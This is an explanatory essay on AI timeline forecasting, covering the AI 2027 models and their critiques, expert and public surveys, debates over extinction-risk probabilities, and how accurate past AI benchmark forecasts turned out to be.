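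Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the first and sixth gaps than for the rest. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed the effect of removing one kind of feedback, scaled it up for harder cases, and scaled it down for skills the AI would already have gained. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the guesses, got a range of 0.8 to 45 months, and kept it because it seemed roughly right. The arithmetic makes his reasoning easier to inspect but does not make the guesses more accurate.

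In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch warned that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. All the forecasters adjusted for what the models left out. Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than the median from either of his models, and FutureSearch's was 2033.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the forecast after reading the text and the code. titotal mainly criticised the superexponential curve, accepting that growth might speed up but seeing no good reason to make each doubling exactly 10% quicker than the last. A working month is about 20 working days, or 4.3 doublings longer than a day, so the rule implies that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes about a third less time than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because AI learns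 from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

The forecasters argued for the curve partly because companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, but this supports the opposite conclusion. If companies held older models longer before release, more time passed between generations than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower. On their page, Lifland and Jurkovic now describe the argument as mistaken.

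titotal also showed how little the starting horizon mattered. A Reddit user had replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still produced a median of 2035, with mid-2026 as the most likely date. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so drastically should also lower the chance that growth is already superexponential. That is a fair objection to the test as a forecast, but the test still shows that the choice of curve could produce early dates almost regardless of the measured horizon.

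Other criticisms concerned differences between the text and the code. The text presented a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested AI would reach the required score in 2026, but the simulation used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's extended to January 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the ranges in a table, but still thought the presentation misleading. A graph that members of the team had shared as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model. Its caption described doublings that got 15% easier, while the model used 10%.

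titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable values and matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The past data could not distinguish between them.

### The reply and the corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model well and that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary. They did not accept that the model was bad, and repeated this in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that a model limited to what the data could confirm would leave out important factors. They also said that someone who accepted the rest of the model but ruled out superexponential growth, except from AI's effect on research, would still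 give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

This exchange leaves the early date possible but weakens the case for treating it as a result of the data. A revision Lifland made in May 2025, before titotal published, also weakens that case. Responding to other feedback, he changed the model, and his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second. The largest change came from better modelling of diminishing returns, the tendency of further improvements to take more research than earlier ones, which added 13 months to the first method's median.

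The team also found a programming error. If AI sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the factor halfway should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this moved the model's median by about nine months. Both problems were in the model's structure, so the original ranges did not account for them.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal objected most to people making life decisions on the basis of the model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Defenders of the forecast replied that doing nothing also relies on a prediction, usually that AI will progress slowly. In AI policy, a plan that suits every timeline may not exist. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might seek a job with the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise.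 If the short timeline is right, there may also be too little time to build and test a better model before acting.

These are good reasons to take rough forecasts seriously, but they do not make any particular date more reliable. Another critic of the forecast noted that if experienced forecasters believe in a date and can find equations that produce it, their judgement is evidence, but of a different kind from a trend that points to the same date without adjustment.

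Lifland said that the model had changed both his own timeline and Kokotajlo's, so it did more than reflect what they already believed. But he agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust it. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### How the successor model works

The AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the software. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and its software needs half as much computing power to get the same result, its effective compute rises eightfold.

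The model works as a loop. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and researchers can run experiments faster. The number of experiments also depends on the company's available computing power. How much the company learns from each one depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The results improve the software, which raises effective compute again, although improvements get harder to find as research continues.

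In this version, the time horizon has a narrower role. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model uses METR's trend to calculate how much effective compute that horizon requires. The loop determines when a company will reach that amount.

The model continues beyond the Automated Coder to AI that matches the best human researchers, and then to superintelligence. Whether successive doublings get faster or slower matters at this stage too. With Lifland's central inputs, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of progress. The doublings would then have no finite time limit like the one in the 40-month example. But in 38% of simulations, successive doublings get faster.

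With Lifland's central inputs and superexponential growth, the old model's first method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031, almost five years later. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives, and roughly one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to the computing power that experiments need, and to revised inputs. Improvements to the modelling changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI did.

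The forecast date still depended on the shape of the horizon curve. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, it arrived in 2030.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the team wanted an alternative to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to locate the milestone and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

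An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1. The simple version of their method has three inputs, which Kokotajlo estimated as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

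The target is less of a problem here than it was for the time horizon. The full model suggested a target of 32 instead of 20, but using 32 adds less than four months. The current uplift is harder to establish. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs, an uplift of 4 puts the Automated Coder in September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 in spring 2030.

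Records of actual work might help narrow this range, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied an uplift of more than 2 for researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions or conclusion. Forecasters who use uplift therefore have a clearer target, though they are less certain of its current value.

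In the full model, the current uplift and its growth rate help determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as effective compute rises. The Automated Coder arrives when AI alone can do the full range of those tasks.

The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow, with central estimates of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

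### What the data fix and what the modeller chooses

Measurements constrain the models' past values, such as horizons, benchmark scores, computing power and revenue. The modeller chooses how far the trends will continue, what level counts as the milestone, and how much AI's progress will speed up further progress. Some evidence bears on these choices, but it is consistent with very different dates.

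An early-2030s date does not depend on the curve that titotal criticised. Kwa's simpler model for METR does not use the time horizon or assume that its growth is superexponential. It assumes that the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the whole research process, so research labour becomes at most twice as productive when AI has automated half the work, and at most 100 times as productive at 99%. The model still gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation.

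Kwa's model depends on continued growth in computing power and on how readily better AI turns into automated work. Kwa found that, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it, the date moved beyond 2036 only when slow automation was combined with strongly diminishing returns. He could not usefully test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

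*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the same seven-month doubling time but assumes that the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of computing power. Under OpenAI's projection of its future computing power, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. This assumption has the opposite effect to superexponential growth, and it too has only limited experimental support.

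A forecaster's expectations can also influence these choices. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

In their final forecasts, judgement matters most for the late dates. Their dates for a 10% chance of the Automated Coder arriving all fell between January and June 2027, but their dates for a 90% chance were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. A government that asked only how soon the milestone might come would miss that the three differ by up to 40 years on how long it might take.

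## Can surveyed dates and risk probabilities guide policy?

A timeline model has explicit inputs, so a critic can change one and see how the forecast date changes. Survey respondents usually give only their conclusions. A survey can draw on thousands of people instead of a model's three or four builders, but its result is hard to interpret without knowing who answered, how the question defined its terms and how the surveyors combined the answers.

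### How 2,778 answers became one date

The dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour come from a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they invited researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues, and offered to pay them. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. The invitation gave few clues to the subject, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would be no more likely to accept. Most respondents knew AI well but had little practice in forecasting it, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than humans.

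Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047, which is not the same as the middle respondent's answer. If three researchers gave a milestone a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, the average would be 50% and the pooled date would be 2050, although two of the three thought it would probably take longer.

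The format of the question also changed the date. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years. Their pooled answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half received the same definition of the milestone but were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. If the surveyors had used only one format, the headline date would have been about 2040 with fixed probabilities or about 2057 with fixed years, instead of 2047.

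A much larger gap, 69 years, separates the dates for the two milestones. Both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so the time employers would need to adopt the machines should not explain why full automation of labour comes later. The earlier milestone covers every task, and the later one covers every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

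Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question about occupations after answering others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and trying to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a hard case may have led them to give later dates, and some may have considered adoption despite being told not to. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, since a small change of wording should not move a well-founded date by decades.

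These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because respondents gave them a year before the first reasoning models appeared and opinion was already changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The wording of the question stayed much the same, so the shift is better evidence that researchers' expectations changed than either date is of when full automation will happen.

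### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting events such as elections and wars. Many of the same people answer again, so the institute can tell whether a result changed because people revised their views or because different people responded. In one question, respondents compare AI's expected impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, on a scale where 8 stands for electricity and 9 for agriculture. Among experts who answered it in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

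The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's newest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

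The date of 2050 is therefore conditional, and a briefing that drops the condition makes AGI sound nearer than the experts think it is. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, and the median expert may not be the same person on both.

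The panel's shorter-term forecasts soon looked too cautious. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028, but going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or five to ten months at the doubling times METR has observed. This is weak evidence that the panel's AGI date is also too late, because METR's tasks cover a small part of the work in the AGI definition.

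Even a carefully designed panel can produce numbers that are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics found an error in how it presented one question. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events, not how likely the events were, so a panellist who expects 60% of the panel to call future progress "rapid" is not giving rapid progress a 60% chance.

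### Do definitions explain the disagreement?

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to US adults and to its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. The 39% would be the same whether those adults were all certain of such a discovery or all thought it only slightly more likely than not.

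Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how Anthropic collected the answers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the results to match the US population. An internal poll reached 1,334 staff from every department. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded them. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the share was 44%.

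Neither adjustment comes close to closing the gap with the staff, and different definitions cannot explain it, because both groups judged the same milestone. They also largely agreed on what AI could already do, but they differed over the future of their own jobs. Employed adults thought on average that by 2030 AI could do tasks that take up 28% of their working time, while staff thought 75%. The researchers suggest that the two groups have had different experiences of AI's abilities. Staff use the most advanced models every day, which may make them better informed. They also chose to work at a company betting on rapid progress, which may make them too optimistic about its speed. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

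| Survey | Milestone | What the figure is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Year when the averaged forecast reaches 50% | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Year when the averaged forecast reaches 50% | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals at non-physical work | Median expert's year, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
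| Sacher and colleagues, 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | Share of US adults who expect it by 2030 | 39% |
| Sacher and colleagues, 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | Share of Anthropic staff who expect it by 2030 | 91% |

Definitions explain some of the spread between published dates. The AI Futures Project's medians for the Automated Coder fall around 2028 to 2030, two decades before the panel's date for AGI. Much of that gap is reasonable, because the panel's AGI covers every desk job and not just coding. The panel's AGI is in some ways easier to reach than the 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence, since it excludes physical work and may cost more than a human, but it is harder in other ways, since it must be on sale and beat the best professionals. The panel's date is slightly later than the survey's, even though its experts answered after more than two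 years of rapid progress. The two surveys also questioned different people and pooled their answers differently, so nobody can say how much of the difference in their dates is due to the definitions.

Experts still disagree when they all answer the same question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of both would remain even if the questions were better defined.

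### Probabilities of extinction

Survey estimates of catastrophic risk vary even more. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 9%. The median answers to three questions that were more directly about extinction or permanent loss of human power were 5% or 10%.

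In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters worked through several stages of discussion over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups had a financial incentive to persuade the other, but few people changed their minds. The institute also surveyed the public, and college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events.

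In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on such figures. To limit people's freedom legitimately, they write, a government must give reasons those people can examine, especially when the burdens fall unevenly, as they would if it restricted the open release of AI models. A probability can be such a reason only if the forecaster can justify it, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of doing so.

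Forecasters usually estimate the probability of an event from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that trends don't help either, because deaths caused by AI so far are too few to extrapolate from and would reflect today's technology rather than the kind people fear.

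A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on assumptions with much less support and do not address whether people would lose control of such AI.

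That leaves subjective judgement, which people might still trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a record could not show who is right about very small risks. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, and so rates a one-in-a-million event at 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the second forecaster misstates the probability on only about one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

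That number depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. A few hundred questions about rare events can therefore show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. But nobody has 300 past events that resemble losing control of advanced AI, so the argument about records depends on the missing reference class after all.

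### The case for stating a number anyway

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for events of this kind. Hickman argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who has been right about AI progress. They can also be used alongside scenarios and verbal predictions.

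Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help policymakers, since checking those forecasts against outcomes shows which forecasters are skilled. The remaining disagreement is over whether skill at forecasting milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. It is probably weak evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. It does not show that the experts' 3% is right, because extinction also depends on whether people keep control of powerful AI, and no forecaster has a track record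 on that question.

Numerical estimates can also show disagreements that words hide. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 12% could both sign a statement calling it "serious". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that numbers can be misunderstood too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%, which bewildered experts. But without the figure, they could not have seen how far their views differed from hers, and might have thought she agreed with them.

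A single probability can still leave out how strong the evidence behind it is. A forecaster who is torn equally between one in ten and one in ten thousand should report about 5%, the average of the two. That figure is right for calculating expected harm, but it looks the same as a 5% backed by thousands of observations, so forecasters need to report the range and their reasons with it.

### When the exact probability matters

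The most general reply to the sceptics is that a government cannot avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing also implies a view of it. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost £1,000 billion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster without the measure, the expected saving is *p* × 0.5 × £1,000 billion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects the measure purely because it is poor value is implicitly treating the risk as lower than that.

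If one group of advisers puts the risk at 0.4% and another at 3%, both should support the measure. If the measure cost £10 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and only the second group should support it. Rough probabilities can therefore justify cheap precautions but not expensive ones, and the objections to extinction estimates matter most when the policy is expensive.

The calculation also fails for extinction itself, because people disagree about how large the loss would be. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make the loss so large that even a tiny probability justifies almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Their point about legitimacy also still stands, because a minister might privately believe in a 3% risk and still be unable to give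 the developers of open models a reason they could examine.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations have a similar weakness. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but does not show that the risk is low.

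Another reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay identified a problem with the surveys that better forecasting would not solve. The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes is a clear starting point for deciding whether to deflect it. AI has no comparable case in which nobody intervenes, because companies try to make their models controllable as part of ordinary product development. A respondent who answers 5% may have assumed strict regulation, none, or something in between. The extinction questions in the 2023 survey did not ask for separate probabilities under different policies, so the answers cannot help a minister choose between those policies.

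## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Some of the many smaller predictions that forecasters have made about AI can now be checked against events, though a probability of extinction cannot.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 4% to an event that then happens scores (0.04 − 1)², or about 0.92. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

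Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the score to expect is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term does not depend on the answer, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters worsen their expected score if they report a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

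A forecaster who correctly gives events a 4% chance will score 0.92 one time in 25. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can only be judged over many forecasts. Even 25 independent forecasts of 4% would be weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about an 8% chance of seeing three or more of those events happen. A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If a rival gave the event a 40% chance, ten times the first forecaster's figure, and it happened, that is a reason to give the rival more weight next time. AI forecasts are harder to assess because one unexpectedly good model can worsen the scores of a dozen forecasts at once, and those forecasts then count for much less than a dozen independent tests.

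### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first round with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. The forecasts had given scores that high a very low probability. Recognition of actions in video also improved somewhat faster than forecast, while robustness, tested with images altered to fool the AI, improved more slowly.

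The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been too high. A forecast's measured accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the closing date. Even so, the forecasters had given almost no chance to a jump of that size and had not expected MATH to pass 50% until 2025, which Steinhardt had thought too optimistic. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but does not explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a participant who later co-authored *AI 2027*, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit.

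Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the Hypermind group was close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts by then, and the results fell at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU. His forecasts were about as accurate as those of the Metaculus crowd, though he acknowledged that two results are very few to judge by. The superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given forecasts only for later years, so he compared them with Metaculus's newer forecast for 2024. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that MMLU would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. If those percentiles had been well placed, each chance would have been about 5%.

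### Test scores and the wider world in 2025

Forecasts of AI test scores had improved by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people. Most were early in AI-related careers, and half expected human-level machines by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
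| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts erred in both directions, and two of the five were almost exact. The revenue forecasts were too low, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8 times. The same respondents overestimated public concern threefold, so they were not simply too cautious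 about AI's effects outside the laboratory.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. These results give no evidence of forecasting skill, but three ratings by one company are too few to show that the forecasters had none.

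Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as well as those who expected such machines later. Someone may expect them later because they foresee slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work. Predicting next year's scores accurately is therefore little evidence that a respondent's date is right.

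Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, and her next forecast looked wrong within two months. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she thought 24 was much too low and guessed over 100.

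The mistake in Cotra's original forecast was mostly the choice of trend, since five hours doubling every four months reaches 40 hours by the end of the year. The forecast may still turn out not to be a bad one. The November report that GPT-6 Astra could manage about a working week would put the result near her 80th percentile, and results should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five. If later models have not gone far beyond a working week, her revised guess will have been further off than her original forecast.

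### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* contained enough dated figures for the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, to grade its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group averaged across categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and it did not want one topic to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%.

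The single figure covers predictions that varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that the group had circulated in 2025. One of the predictions made in words was that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group found a lead of at most two months.

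The scenario was least accurate about how much AI speeds up software research. The team wrote it before METR published a trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project later said that its estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The team had misjudged the current speedup as much as the future one, and nobody could have caught the error by watching benchmarks.

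By August the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This estimate is not strictly comparable with the earlier one because it excludes old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group also recorded some clear misses for 2026. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and public concern had not risen in the poll the group had chosen. The group chose the measures and weights used to grade its own work, but it published both, so readers can recalculate the grade.

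### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Forecasts of test scores can be checked within a year, but none of the group's dates for its main milestones has arrived yet, so only its revisions to those dates can be examined. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

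| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
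| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his forecast was now around 2030, with "lots of uncertainty". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University who had called the scenario a work of fiction, took this as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that the United States had built its AI policy on speculation. He also wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

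Kokotajlo's new median implied a slightly less than even chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2029, so it could not support Marcus's flat denial. Newspapers made a related mistake in January. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline", but the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the project's website that came from Lifland's inputs.

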